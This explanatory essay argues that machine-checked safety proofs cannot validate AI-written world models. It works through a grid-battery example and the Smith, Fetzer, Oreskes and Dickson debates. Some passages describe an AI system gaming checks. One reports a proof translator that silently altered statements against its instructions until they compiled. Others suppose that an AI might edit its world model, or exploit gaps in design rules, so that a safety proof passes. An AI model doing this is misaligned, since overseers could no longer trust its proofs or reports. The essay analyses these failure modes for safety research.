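# Why AI-generated world models cannot be checked the way proofs can

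## What a safety proof shows and what it takes on trust

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of AI safety proposals that would let an AI system act only after a computer has established, by mathematical proof or a sound bound on probability, that the system's behaviour meets a written safety requirement. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) named and defined the family in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, largely because they were dissatisfied with testing. Testers can find examples of dangerous behaviour, but finding none does not rule out danger in cases they did not try. A proof covers every case, but only within a mathematical description of the world, and researchers increasingly expect AI systems to write both the description and the proof.

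Engineers distinguish verification, which means showing that a design meets its specification within a model, from validation, which means gathering evidence that the model and the specification fit the real situation and the system's purpose. To validate a model, they look for evidence that it is adequate for the specification, meaning that it is accurate enough, in the places that matter to that specification, for its conclusions to hold in reality. Computers have become very good at verification. Whether they can become as good at validation depends on what a proof contains.

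### Model, specification and verifier

A guaranteed safe system has three components besides the AI. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions change its surroundings. The safety specification states, in the model's terms, which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier shows that the AI meets the specification relative to the model. It may produce a formal proof, an upper bound on the probability of a violation or, if neither is feasible, an estimate of such a bound that converges with more computation.

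In an appendix, Dalrymple and colleagues write the components as functions. With S for the states of the world, A for actions, O for observations, Π for the set of all policies and M for the set of all world models, they are:

- a policy π: (O × A)* × O → Δ(A), a rule that turns the history of observations and actions into a probability distribution over the next action (the AI controller is a policy);
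- a world model m: S × A → P(Δ(O × S)), which takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next;
- a specification ψ: Π × M → [0, 1], which gives each pair of policy and model a value;
- a verifier V: Π × M → P([0, 1]), which computes or estimates that value.

The guarantee holds when V(π, m) lies in a permissible range. In the simplest case, it is a theorem of the form "in model M, system S satisfies φ".

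Every term in that sentence is a mathematical object. The specification and the verifier each take a policy and a model as input, not the actual power station, road or hospital. If a pump fails in the real installation and nobody changes the model, the theorem is still true. To conclude from the theorem that the installation will be safe, one needs the further premise that M is adequate for φ.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* includes this premise in its definition, as a condition that the world model should cover all future effects that bear on the specification and, where feasible, over-approximate them, which means allowing at least everything the real system can do. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that the verifier does not establish this condition. They want the model to be interpretable, so that people have grounds for trusting it, and open to monitoring while the system runs. They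 also calculate how doubt about the model weakens the guarantee. If there is reason to believe that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a policy that provably meets its specification over n steps in the model meets it in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A year contains 105,120 five-minute steps, so an ε of one in a million leaves a guarantee of about 90% for the year. The proof does not help establish ε, which has to come from evidence about the world.

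### Who writes the world model

Some world models deserve much more trust than others. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of obtaining a world model by how much safety each would give if it succeeded.

| Level | World model | Role of AI in writing it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and the implementation | None |
| 1 | A black-box simulator | Machine learning produces it, in a form people cannot read |
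| 2 | A machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people can test by asking whether it gives enough credence to particular human-made models | Machine learning produces it |
| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models that human experts have audited in full | AI may write it; people audit it |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of physical law | AI may write it, if the proof succeeds |
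| 5 | None; the specification holds in every possible world | No model to write |

One system can use models at different levels, such as a strong model of its sensors and a weaker one of the people around it. Engineers have written adequate models by hand for aircraft controllers and other settings they know or control. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that this will work for systems that deal directly with human users, the world economy or a sensitive ecosystem. They suggest having large language models write the world models for those systems as probabilistic programs, whose random choices define a probability distribution over outcomes. They place the result at level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit it, and name predictive accuracy as one of the main difficulties.

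Later proposals also have AI help build the world model. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's May 2026 thesis for a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, calls for people and AI systems to develop world models and specifications together. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes that an agent in unfamiliar surroundings have a language model write a world model on the spot, as a program in PRISM, a language for describing systems with random behaviour. A verifier would check the program and report counterexamples or structural inconsistencies, and the language model would revise it.

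### A grid battery and two models of it

Ammann's list of possible applications includes the dispatch of energy systems, and a small example from that field shows where adequacy matters. Suppose an AI controller runs a grid battery, a container of lithium-ion cells that a utility charges when electricity is cheap and discharges when it is expensive. Every five minutes the controller sets the power u as a fraction of the maximum, from 0 to 1. The specification φ is that the cells never exceed 55 °C. The coolant enters at 25 °C, so if x is the number of degrees by which the cells are warmer than the incoming coolant, φ becomes x ≤ 30.

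Running at full power warms the cells by 2 degrees per step, and lower power warms them in proportion. The cooling system removes a tenth of x per step. An AI that learns this from the operating records might write what can be called the proportional model:

x_next = x − 0.1x + 2u

An AI that had also read the manual of the coolant pump might write something else. Suppose the pump reaches full output when the cells reach 40 °C, that is, at x = 15, and from there on removes 1.5 degrees per step however hot the cells become. That gives the capped model:

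x_next = x − 0.1·min(x, 15) + 2u

The utility has so far run the battery at no more than 70% of its maximum power. At that level, heating and cooling balance at x = 14, so the cells settle at 39 °C, and every recorded reading is below 40 °C. The two models make the same predictions for all of these readings.

The new controller may use full power, which is safe in the proportional model. The proof is that if x is at most 30 and u at most 1, the next x is at most 27 + 2 = 29, which is below 30. A battery that starts within the limit therefore stays within it, whatever power the controller chooses. This proof fails in the capped model, because at full power the cells gain 2 degrees per step and lose at most 1.5. Starting from 25 °C, they pass 40 °C at step 14 and 55 °C at step 44, after three hours and forty minutes. The controller therefore violates φ on an evening of high prices, when it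 uses full power for four hours.

A proof checker can confirm both results. They do not contradict each other, because one is about the proportional model and the other is about the capped model. Neither theorem shows which model describes the pump in the container, because that depends on the hardware.

### Why the author of a proof does not matter

*From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (Mejari, Piga and Forgione, 2026) explains why people trust machine-checked proofs, using the example of Lean, a programming language in which one can write theorems and their proofs. In Lean, a statement is a type, just as "real number" is a type, and a proof is an object of that type. A number ρ has the type "real number", and an object h can have the type "ρ < 1". Constructing such an h proves that ρ < 1. A small program, the kernel, checks a proof mechanically by checking that the object has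 the type its author claims.

Authors rarely build these objects by hand. They write short commands, such as "rewrite the goal with this known equivalence" or "apply induction", and other parts of Lean turn the commands into an object for the kernel. The battery proof would resemble a lemma that Mejari and colleagues use for teaching, in which a system with x_next = ax and |a| ≤ 1 never leaves an interval [−r, r] in which it starts. They prove the claim for one step with a chain of inequalities, then extend it to all steps by induction. For the battery, the chain would include 0.9x ≤ 27 and 2u ≤ 2. If an author wrote 0.9x ≤ 20 instead, carelessly or to deceive, the kernel would reject the proof because no rule derives that line from x ≤ 30.

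This is why an untrusted AI may write the proof. Finding a proof may take enormous search and ingenuity, but checking it doesn't depend on how it was found. In *Trace-Tree Magmas* (2026), a work on automated algebra, the search tools may miss a result or produce a file that Lean rejects, but they cannot make a false theorem pass. *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (2026) treats even Lean's own proof-generating machinery as untrusted, because with its mathematical library it runs to millions of lines of code; the kernel catches the errors, "whether accidental or deliberate". The workflow in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) includes no human review of proofs.

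The part that must be taken on trust is small. *A Survey on Theorem Provers in Formal Methods* (2019) describes the de Bruijn criterion, the principle that a small checker should guarantee the correctness of all the mathematics in the system. The kernel of HOL Light, another proof assistant, has only several hundred lines of code. Not every theorem prover meets the criterion. A bug in a kernel could also let a false proof through, so *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), a large collaborative effort in algebra, describes trust in Lean as conditional on a correct implementation of the kernel. A reader must also check which axioms a theorem depends on. Lean's placeholder "sorry" closes any goal without proof, but Lean warns when an author uses it and lists it among those axioms.

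Lean's strictness can expose gaps that experts miss. Mejari and colleagues formalised a lemma from a standard textbook on system identification, the field that builds models of dynamical systems from data. One step of the textbook proof changes the order of summation in an infinite double sum. Lean required a justification for this step, and while looking for one, they found that the conclusion holds with probability one, whereas the lemma's wording suggests that it holds for every possible sequence of noise. They constructed a counterexample to the stronger claim themselves.

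### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

The kernel checks a proof against a formal statement, but it doesn't check whether that statement expresses what its author meant. As Mejari and colleagues put it, "the kernel only checks proofs, not statements". *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set (for real numbers, a closed and bounded one) attains its maximum. A faithful version in Lean requires the set to have at least one member. Without that requirement, the theorem is false for the empty set, so nobody can prove it and the mistake is likely to surface. But if "there is a point x such that for every y" is changed to "for every y there is a point x", the statement becomes trivially true, because x can be y itself. The kernel accepts a proof of this version, even though the proof has nothing to do with maxima.

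Safety specifications can have the same problem. Lean defines division for all real numbers and sets y/0 to 0. Suppose an AI formalises the requirement that the battery's cooling keep pace with its heating as "heat output divided by coolant flow stays below a limit". When the pump stops, the flow is zero, so the quotient in Lean is zero and the specification holds when the cells are in most danger. The theorem would be true and the proof correct, even though the specification allows the cooling to fail.

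Such slips occur in practice. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean. Experts judged that it handled 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones unfaithfully. In 12 cases the cause was a small error by the student, such as a missing transpose that left two matrices with incompatible dimensions. The Lean statement would not compile with the error in it. The system revised each statement until it compiled, so it corrected the error, against its instructions. Any AI that rewrites a formal text until it passes an automated check could make the same kind of change.

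Tests can catch some unfaithful formal statements. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) treats a formal statement of a mathematics problem as suspect when Lean accepts proofs for two different answers. The test flagged 225 statements, and two judges agreed that 187 of them were unfaithful and 17 were faithful. A statement can pass this test and still be unfaithful. *FaithformBench* (2026) likewise describes its conditions for a faithful translation as necessary but not sufficient.

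Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will concentrate in the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to read carefully. Checking a specification is hard but possible, because a reader can compare the formal text with the sentence it is meant to express, whereas there is no such sentence to compare a world model with.

### Why a model has no such checker

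The difficulty does not arise in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), which examines whether an AI that has learned from sequences, such as the moves of a game, has recovered the rules behind them. The paper defines recovery to mean that, for every state of the true world and every sequence that leads to that state, the AI can generate exactly the continuations that the world allows. This definition works because the paper assumes that the true world is a deterministic finite automaton, a finite set of states with fixed rules for moving among them. The true world and the AI's model of it are then both formal objects that can be compared mathematically.

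Games, computer programs and chip designs all allow this kind of comparison. *AI with Authority*, for example, uses automated checks to confirm that a synthesised circuit corresponds to the design text it came from. A container of lithium-ion cells does not come with such an automaton. An engineer could write one, but that would be another model, and we would still need to ask whether it fits the cells.

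For the battery one can say exactly what is missing. Both models belong to a single family:

x_next = 0.9x + 2u + θ·max(0, x − 15)

This is the proportional model when θ = 0 and the capped model when θ = 0.1. At x = 30 and full power, the next value is 29 + 15θ, so the safety proof works when θ is at most 1/15, about 0.067, and the safety claim is false above that. In the utility's records x never reaches 15, so the factor that multiplies θ is zero in every reading and any value of θ fits the data equally well. Mejari and colleagues prove in Lean that if a measurement equals a known factor times an unknown parameter, it determines the parameter if and only if the factor is not zero. This machine-checked theorem establishes that neither the existing data nor more readings of the same kind can settle whether θ is low enough for safety.

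A careful author could prove safety for the whole family with "θ ≤ 1/15" as an explicit hypothesis. The kernel would accept the proof, and the theorem would hold whatever the pump does. But it would support a conclusion about the container only if θ is at most 1/15 there, which someone has to check by examining the pump or running the cells hot.

Adequacy is a weaker requirement than truth. If the real value of θ were 0.05, both models would be false. The cells at full power would level off at 50 °C, which is 5 degrees above the proportional model's prediction but still under the limit. The proportional model would therefore be adequate for φ, but not for a specification with a limit of 48 °C.

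So the skill and honesty of a model's author matter again. If the proof fails, an AI that must deliver both a world model and a proof of safety can change either the controller or the model. Replacing min(x, 15) with x in the model makes the battery proof succeed without contradicting any reading. The AI could make this change without intending to deceive anyone. Delgrange proposes using the verifier's feedback as a training reward for the language model that writes the world model. Rewarding programs that pass would favour whichever change is easier, unless something else in the training penalises poor predictions.

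Delgrange gives the example of a delivery robot that has learned mostly in the main corridor of a warehouse and finds a promising shortcut it has rarely visited. Its world model predicts that the shortcut is safe, because the data include none of the forklifts that drive there. He wants the verifier to mark such a route as uncertified, and he wants verification to be treated as continuing calibration of the model against the environment. This calibration requires observations, and in the terms used above it belongs to validation.

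### What a machine can check in a model

Much of a world model can still be checked mechanically. The most basic check is for consistency, which matters because contradictory assumptions imply every statement, including the statement that the system is safe. If an AI assumed both that the cooling removes at least a tenth of x at every temperature and that it never removes more than 1.5 degrees, the two assumptions would conflict at x = 30, and the kernel would still accept a proof of φ from them. Finding a single run of the battery that satisfies all the assumptions shows that they are consistent.

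A program can also track units and reject a formula that adds watts to degrees. It can confirm that the probabilities of the possible next states sum to one in a model with chance events, and that conservation laws hold in a physical model. For the battery, the heat the cells produce must equal the heat they store plus the heat the coolant removes. Each of these checks catches real mistakes and takes little enough computation for an AI to run it on every draft.

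Comparing the model with another model goes further. At level 2 of the scale above, people test whether a learned model assigns credence to models from the scientific literature. At level 4, a proof shows that the model follows from physical law, but it doesn't settle facts about the particular installation. When a new model agrees with an older one, the evidence for the older model also supports the new one, but any errors in the older model carry over too. Two models that an AI has written from the same records may agree because both omit the same thing.

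Both battery models are consistent, their units match, and in each of them the heat that the coolant does not remove stays in the cells. If we add random noise to the temperature, the probabilities in both still sum to one. The models also agree on every reading the utility has. But they imply opposite conclusions about safety, so at most one of them can be adequate for φ, and no check that both pass can identify it. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) provides similar evidence, since only 28 of the 134 AI-written game models that ran correctly matched the reference exactly. Ammann concedes that in climate science, epidemiology and other sciences with uncertain causal structure, verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness.

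Comparing the two models is useful because it shows where their predictions differ. After two hours at full power from a cold start, the proportional model predicts a cell temperature of 43.4 °C and the capped model predicts 45.4 °C. Both temperatures are well below the limit, and the difference is large enough to measure with a thermometer.

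## The critics' case that guarantees stop at the edge of the model

Critics of proof-based safety worry more about facts that no candidate model contains than about choosing between the candidates. Once two models of a battery have been written down, people can use a thermometer to decide between them. Critics first raised the problem of missing facts about ordinary software, decades before anyone proposed that an AI should write the model.

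### What a correctness proof leaves out

On 5 October 1960, the American missile-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The people who assessed the report doubted it because the system was new and the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, was in New York. Nobody ordered a counter-attack. The station's radar signals were in fact reflecting off the rising moon. In *The Limits of Correctness*, a paper for a symposium on accidental nuclear war, Smith (1985) sees no reason to think that a proof of the warning program's correctness would have prevented the alarm.

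Smith argues that a program manipulates descriptions of the world, which its designers write in terms of a model that keeps some features of the world and drops the rest. The program is therefore related to the model, and the model to the world. A correctness proof shows that any system that obeys the program will satisfy the specification. Since designers write both the program and the specification in the model's terms, the proof concerns only the first relationship. Smith writes that "we have no theory" about the second. Even model theory, a branch of logic, studies only how descriptions correspond to models. The designers at Thule had not thought of the moon, so they would probably have left it out of a formal specification too, and a proof could still have succeeded.

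Smith therefore wants computer scientists to replace the word "correctness" with "relative consistency", meaning that two formal descriptions agree. In one of his examples, a program must find numbers A and B whose product is C. Given 14, it returns 1 and 14, which meets the specification but is not what its author wanted. If the author rules out 1, the program can return −1 and −14. A user can catch these mistakes by looking at a few outputs.

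The specification in his refrigerator example is harder to fix. Suppose it requires an internal temperature between 3 and 6 °C. A customer can put a running toaster inside, turn the refrigerator upside down or unplug it. To exclude such cases, the manufacturer would have to describe the refrigerator's surroundings and proper use as well as the refrigerator itself, and nobody can list every relevant circumstance.

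Simulation does not solve this problem, because programmers build simulators from models too. If the utility ran its battery controller through a million evenings in a simulator based on the proportional model, the simulated cells would never overheat. An AI that writes a world model can easily produce any number of these runs, but none of them would be evidence about the pump.

Smith still sees value in proofs, because trying to prove something forces people to state their model explicitly, and they often find mistakes in the process. He also thinks that modelling works better in what he calls systematic domains, such as warehouse inventories, where people have defined the relevant objects and relationships in advance. A machine that acts and then senses the result can learn how good its model was, provided it can recover from its mistakes.

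### Fetzer's argument and the replies to it

The philosopher James Fetzer drew a more drastic conclusion in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He argued that verification researchers had confused algorithms with running programs. An algorithm is a logical structure, so people can prove theorems about it. A running program is part of a physical process, and people know what physical things will do only from experience, which never gives certainty. Fetzer concluded that no deduction can guarantee what a program will do when it runs, and that complete reliability through proof is "not even a theoretical possibility".

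Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and colleagues (1989), in the letter *Editorial Process Verification*, called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". They accused him of attacking a straw man, since verification researchers did not promise an absolute guarantee about hardware and had described the limits of their proofs in technical papers. Fetzer replied that Tony Hoare, a founder of the field, had made such a promise. Fetzer added that he did not consider verification useless but objected to people pursuing it in the false belief that it can guarantee performance.

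Hoare wrote that one can, in principle, deduce from a program's text all the consequences of executing it. Barwise (1989) quoted this sentence in a survey of the dispute, *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, and the mathematician Richard Dudley pointed out that the quotation lacked the words "in any given environment". Barwise answered that "environment" could mean the computer's real surroundings or a mathematical description of them. If it means the real surroundings, Fetzer is right that the deduction is impossible. Hoare is right if it means the description, but his theorem is then useful only to the extent that the description fits the surroundings.

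Barwise considers Fetzer's point true of all applied mathematics. Nobody can prove that a satellite will be in a certain place tomorrow, yet engineers predict orbits very accurately. Such predictions depend on how good the model is, and he thinks models of computers are unusually good because people design the machines and understand them well. He cites the critics William Bevier and two co-authors, who add that a physical logic gate behaves almost exactly like its mathematical counterpart.

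But Barwise separates the correctness of a program from the correctness of a computer system, which must do a real task among real people. Proving the second also requires a model of the surroundings and the users, including their beliefs about the program. He writes that modelling the computer or the solar system is "a piece of cake" by comparison. Proofs about software have been useful because of a model of the computer, so their good record gives little support to proofs about how an AI will affect a hospital or an economy.

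The software-safety researcher Nancy Leveson, one of the ten people who signed the letter against Fetzer, later made Smith's point. In her column *Are You Sure Your Software Will Not Kill Anyone?* (2020), quoted by the blogger egdaylight, she writes that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models". She also writes that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements.

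Two later replies limit what follows from Fetzer's argument. Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, refutes the argument's most general form with a specification that every possible behaviour satisfies. Any real program on any real machine therefore meets it, and the proof takes one step. This is the limiting case of level 5 on Dalrymple and colleagues' scale, where the specification holds in every possible world. The proof needs no facts about the machine, but it gives no protection because the specification rules out nothing the machine might do.

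Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, holds that the argument is a problem only for someone who would abandon testing altogether. He also explains why testing cannot replace proof. An experienced driver can predict from a short drive how a car will behave on a steep hill, but a computer system can be like a car that runs well until exactly 26 leaves blow underneath it, and then explodes. A proof covers such inputs if the model includes the leaves.

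### Open systems and models that fit equally well

Earth scientists met the same difficulty with computer models of climate and groundwater. In *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (1994), Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz claim that nobody can verify or validate a numerical model of a natural system, because natural systems are never closed and more than one model can produce the same results. By verification they mean showing that the model is true of nature, a much stronger requirement than engineers mean by the word.

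A system is open if things outside the model can affect it. The battery is open. Its specification, that the cells stay below 55 °C, became x ≤ 30 only because the coolant enters at 25 °C. Suppose the proportional model is right about the pump, but a heatwave warms the incoming coolant to 36 °C. At full power x settles at 20, so the theorem x ≤ 30 is still true, but the cells settle at 56 °C. The model is right about x but doesn't include the weather's effect on the coolant.

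The second reason is that matching data cannot prove a model true. If a model is true, the data it predicts will appear, but another model may predict the same data. Inferring that the model is true because the data appear is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. The utility's temperature records, for example, fit every value of θ. Oreskes and colleagues argue that agreement with observations can only partially confirm a model. They think people can judge models only relative to one another, and that the main value of models is heuristic, meaning that they help people think about a system.

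Not all modellers accept this. Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, found statements in the ecological literature that validation is essential and others that it is impossible. Much of this conflict disappears under the engineers' definition of validation, which requires only that a model be adequate. Weisberg argues in *Validating Idealized Models* that scientists often simplify models deliberately, so a theory of how evidence confirms the truth of hypotheses is a poor guide for assessing them. He wants a separate theory of validation for such models.

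Guaranteed safe AI likewise needs models that are adequate, not true, so the impossibility claim of Oreskes and colleagues does not defeat it. Their point about competing models is more serious, because models that agree on all the data can disagree about the one thing the specification covers. Evidence can separate such models, but it is better at ruling a model out than at confirming one. In the two-hour test at full power, a reliable reading of 45.4 °C would rule out the proportional model, while a reading of 43.4 °C would be consistent with every model that predicts that value. People can plan such a measurement only if they have thought of a rival model, and at Thule nobody had thought of a model that included the moon.

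### From a Mars lander to guaranteed safe AI

In August 2024, Andrew Dickson used these arguments against two AI safety proposals: the framework of Dalrymple and colleagues, and *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), in which the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argue that mathematical proof is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. The first of his five challenges is that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to machines in the physical world.

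Dickson's main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a tool called PropCheck to show that the lander's software would not fail because of internal faults. They did not prove that the rover would land safely, or that a defective transistor would not stop the computer. Dickson puts the historical failure rate of Mars missions at about 50% and cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20% of the failure risk to software. On these figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate only to about 40%. He also argues that a proof that a self-driving car would never crash would be worth a great deal of money, so the absence of such proofs suggests that they are not feasible.

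Defenders of the proposals correctly replied that Dickson had attacked a claim of zero failure, whereas Dalrymple and colleagues also accept an upper bound on the probability of harm. However, the verifier calculates that bound within the model, so the chance that the model is inadequate must be added to it. If the proven bound is one in a billion and there is a 1% chance that the model is inadequate, the overall bound is just over 1%, and proving a lower bound within the model would hardly change it.

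They also pointed to bridges, which engineers have built by the millions with equations whose range of validity they know, and which rarely collapse. A proof checker could confirm that an AI's design follows the engineers' rules. But those rules work because the people who use them want the bridge to stand. Someone who wanted it to fall could look for a design that follows every rule but exploits something the rules omit. An AI that searches through many designs for one that passes the check might find the same gap without wanting the bridge to fall. The record of models written by careful human engineers is therefore weak evidence about models an AI writes under pressure to produce a proof.

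Dickson's first challenge still holds as a limit on what proofs can guarantee, but it is not a reason to do without them. Dickson himself recommends proofs for finding faults in software.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that the framework of Dalrymple and colleagues has not solved the safety problem but "just moved it around a bit", because someone must now convince him that the world model matches the world. He maintains Hypothesis, a tool that tests Python programs with randomly generated inputs, and he supports formal verification as one method among several. He would rather spend time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or would not be a problem.

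Threat modelling also relies on someone's picture of the world, and proponents of explicit models answer that a written picture is easier to criticise. But threat modelling involves looking for problems that nobody has listed, while verification begins only after the list is made. Hatfield-Dodds's preference makes most sense for a new kind of system, where the list probably omits something important.

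He also objects that nobody can reason formally about the weights of a large neural network, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Treating the weights as exact real numbers would simplify the proof, but computers round them, so the conclusions might not apply to the network that runs.

This objection does not affect every design. The battery proof in the proportional model holds for any controller. In the capped model, the utility could put a small program between the controller and the battery, to reduce any request for power that exceeds

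u_max = (30 − x + 0.1·min(x, 15)) / 2

This allows full power until the cells reach 54.5 °C and 75% power at 55 °C, where heating and cooling balance. Anyone can prove from the formula that x never passes 30, without knowing anything about the network that makes the requests. But the proof is about the capped model, and an engineer who had the pump's limit wrong would get the wrong formula.

Hatfield-Dodds is also sceptical of a different plan, in which AI writes verified software tools that people use instead of a general AI. He expects machine learning to outperform explicit software at many tasks. He also thinks a tool can easily be turned into an agent, because a user can ask it which action is best, have a robot carry out the answer, and repeat the process. Requiring a proof before each action would address the second problem wherever the robot's owner enforces the requirement, but it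 would not make the tools more competitive with machine learning.

### Which threats need a model of everything

Dickson's second challenge is that the gravest threats are too complex to model. His example is a machine that synthesises DNA and comes with a proof that its products are harmless. He argues that predicting what a new virus would do to a person would require simulating the virus and the body for years. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated a specially simplified cell of about two billion atoms for 20 minutes of its life. A human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells, and they are more complicated.

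Hatfield-Dodds says the same proposal would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". He says the obstacle is a lack of knowledge as well as computing power, since biologists do not know what much of the genetic material in the human body does.

Proponents reply that a DNA synthesiser can screen orders without simulating a body, by comparing each one with a list of known pathogens, such as smallpox, whose complete sequence is public. A stricter machine would reject any sequence without a digital signature from a regulator. Both rules are precise because a DNA sequence can be written as a string in a four-letter alphabet, so it is feasible to prove that the software enforces them.

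This reply works for the pathogens on the list, but a newly designed virus would pass the comparison. The signature rule would stop that virus only if the regulator recognised the danger from biological evidence. The reply therefore answers the second challenge when the specification is "never make a sequence on this list", but not when it is "never make anything harmful".

Software shows the same contrast. Programmers can prove that a program never writes outside its own memory, but to prove that its ordinary messages will never trigger an unknown fault in someone else's database, they would need a model of every database it might reach. Proving that a chatbot never misinforms, which is Dickson's example, is harder still, because the effect of an answer depends on who reads it and where they repeat it. Even a genuine photograph can mislead people when someone shows it out of context.

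### How much one must measure

Dickson's third challenge is that even a perfect model needs a starting point, and people cannot measure the present state of most important systems in enough detail to supply one. In 2024, scientists at Google finished mapping a fragment of human brain about one-millionth the size of the whole. The map took several years and 1.4 petabytes of data, and people still had to correct it by hand. At that rate, a whole brain would take more than a million petabytes. Dickson notes that Dalrymple and colleagues mention the problem of initial conditions in a footnote but propose no solution.

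Proponents answer that a proof does not have to follow a system from one exact starting state. A weight on a frictionless spring keeps the same total energy forever, so an upper limit on its current energy also limits how far it can ever move. The battery proof similarly covers every starting temperature with x at most 30, and a thermometer accurate to within one degree can confirm that the cells are well inside this range.

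The third challenge fails wherever a rough measurement is enough to start a proof, but it holds when small differences grow. If the uncertainty in a forecast doubles every day, forecasting ten more days requires initial measurements about a thousand times as precise, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Nobody has found a quantity like the spring's energy that would bound what a brain or a society does. One can allow for every state consistent with the measurements, but the resulting bound may be too wide to use, which is part of the wider question of conservative models.

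### A forecast from 2024

As part of the fourth challenge, Dickson predicted that AI would become good at proofs but help much less with models and measurements. He expected major help with guaranteed safety to come only with superintelligence, if at all, and by then it would be too late. He reasoned that a general AI would match a human expert, and human experts had already spent millions of hours on these modelling problems without solving them. He doubted that even a vast number of AI systems at that level would soon do so. Proponents forecast that by 2026 AI would prove theorems at a doctoral level.

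Both sides were right about proofs. By October 2026, AI systems were producing new research-level mathematics, some of it with proofs that Lean could check. AI has also made some progress with world models, as language models can now write ones that run, but a model that runs can still be wrong. Even in games, where there is a reference to compare against, only about a fifth of the working models in the evaluation mentioned earlier matched it exactly.

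Faster AI does not remove the cause of the difference Dickson saw between proving and modelling. An AI can learn to prove theorems by trying millions of times, because a proof checker can check each attempt immediately. Checking whether a model fits the world requires observation. An AI could write a hundred models of the battery in a minute and work out which experiment would best separate them, but the experiment would still take two hours, and someone would have to let the cells run hot. AI may shorten this work by choosing better experiments and operating the instruments, so Dickson's forecast could still fail. His claim about the order in which the two abilities would arrive has held up well so far.

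### Whether this is the machine in the proof

Dickson's fifth challenge is that a customer cannot easily tell whether a machine is the one its proof describes. Suppose the earlier problems have been solved for one design of DNA synthesiser, and a customer receives a machine with a proof that the proof checker accepts. The factory may still have made a mistake, or someone may have added a hidden circuit. To find out, the customer might have to take the machine apart and compare it with the complete design. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet cannot even do that, because the computer is elsewhere and the company can change the program at any time.

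This is Fetzer's gap between an abstract program and a physical machine, except that someone may have widened it on purpose. Proponents respond by proposing a secure chip inside the machine, which would hold a secret cryptographic key and use it to sign messages about the running software. Sensors around the chip would erase the key if anyone tampered with it, so a valid signature would be evidence that the chip was intact.

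The answer reduces the problem because the customer has to trust one chip, its sensors and the factory that installed the key, instead of inspecting the whole synthesiser. Specialists can examine a small component much more thoroughly than a large machine. But the signature shows only that something holds the key. The claim that the sensors will detect every form of tampering is about physical devices, and people have to test it by trying to defeat them. The chip must also control the part of the machine that assembles the DNA, or an attacker could leave the chip alone and rewire the rest.

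In March 2024, a container ship lost power and struck the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, killing six people. Its backup generator supplied the electrical systems but not the propulsion. A proof about the ship's design could have exposed that arrangement if the model had included a loss of main power. But a power source never fails on an ordinary circuit diagram, and a model at the level of atoms would be far too large to use. Even a good proof of the design would not have shown that the shipyard followed it or that the crew maintained the generators after delivery.

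Proponents would record the origin and maintenance of every component and use sensors to compare each machine with its digital model. Dickson concludes that any guarantee about a physical system must come with intensive and continuous inspection. The two positions overlap, since the proponents' records and sensors are a way to do that inspection. Both require someone to pay for inspection throughout the machine's life, and the owner must let the inspectors in. Dickson doubts that the leading AI companies would agree to this.

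## The proponents' case for explicit and uncertain models

Proponents of guaranteed safe AI, including Dalrymple and colleagues, agree with their critics that a guarantee holds only relative to a world model. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, a podcast interview with two co-authors of the framework, Nora Ammann describes the guarantees as relative to a model "which of course makes assumptions" and says the framework is not a way to get a verifiably safe chatbot. Her co-author Ben Goldhaber would say it is "not yet" one. He wants to start with software and physical infrastructure, which are easiest to model, and expand from there.

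Critics conclude from this that the hard part of the safety problem remains unsolved. Dalrymple and colleagues reply with several general arguments for explicit models, which vary a good deal in strength.

### Assumptions that others can challenge

Every method of making AI safe depends on beliefs about the world that could be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a world model merely makes these beliefs explicit. They give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver having to intervene. The developer may conclude that the car will probably fail less than once in a million miles. But other drivers may behave more aggressively around such cars once they get used to them, and the conclusion may then no longer hold. The developer assumed, perhaps without noticing, that other drivers would keep behaving as they did during the test.

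A written calculation makes such assumptions easier to find. Suppose a car has two obstacle sensors, and each misses an obstacle at most once in 1,000 times. If their failures are independent, both miss it at most once in a million times. A regulator who sees the word "independent" can ask whether fog could make both sensors fail together. If fog causes a tenth of each sensor's failures and blinds both at once, both miss an obstacle about once in 10,000 times, which is a hundred times the calculated limit.

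Dalrymple and colleagues want AI developers to state the premises from which they conclude that a system is safe enough, so that regulators and the public can dispute those premises. They write that developers in other safety-critical industries already have to do this. They also hope explicit models will help rivals cooperate, much as governments that distrusted each other could ratify nuclear treaties partly because each could check what the others were doing.

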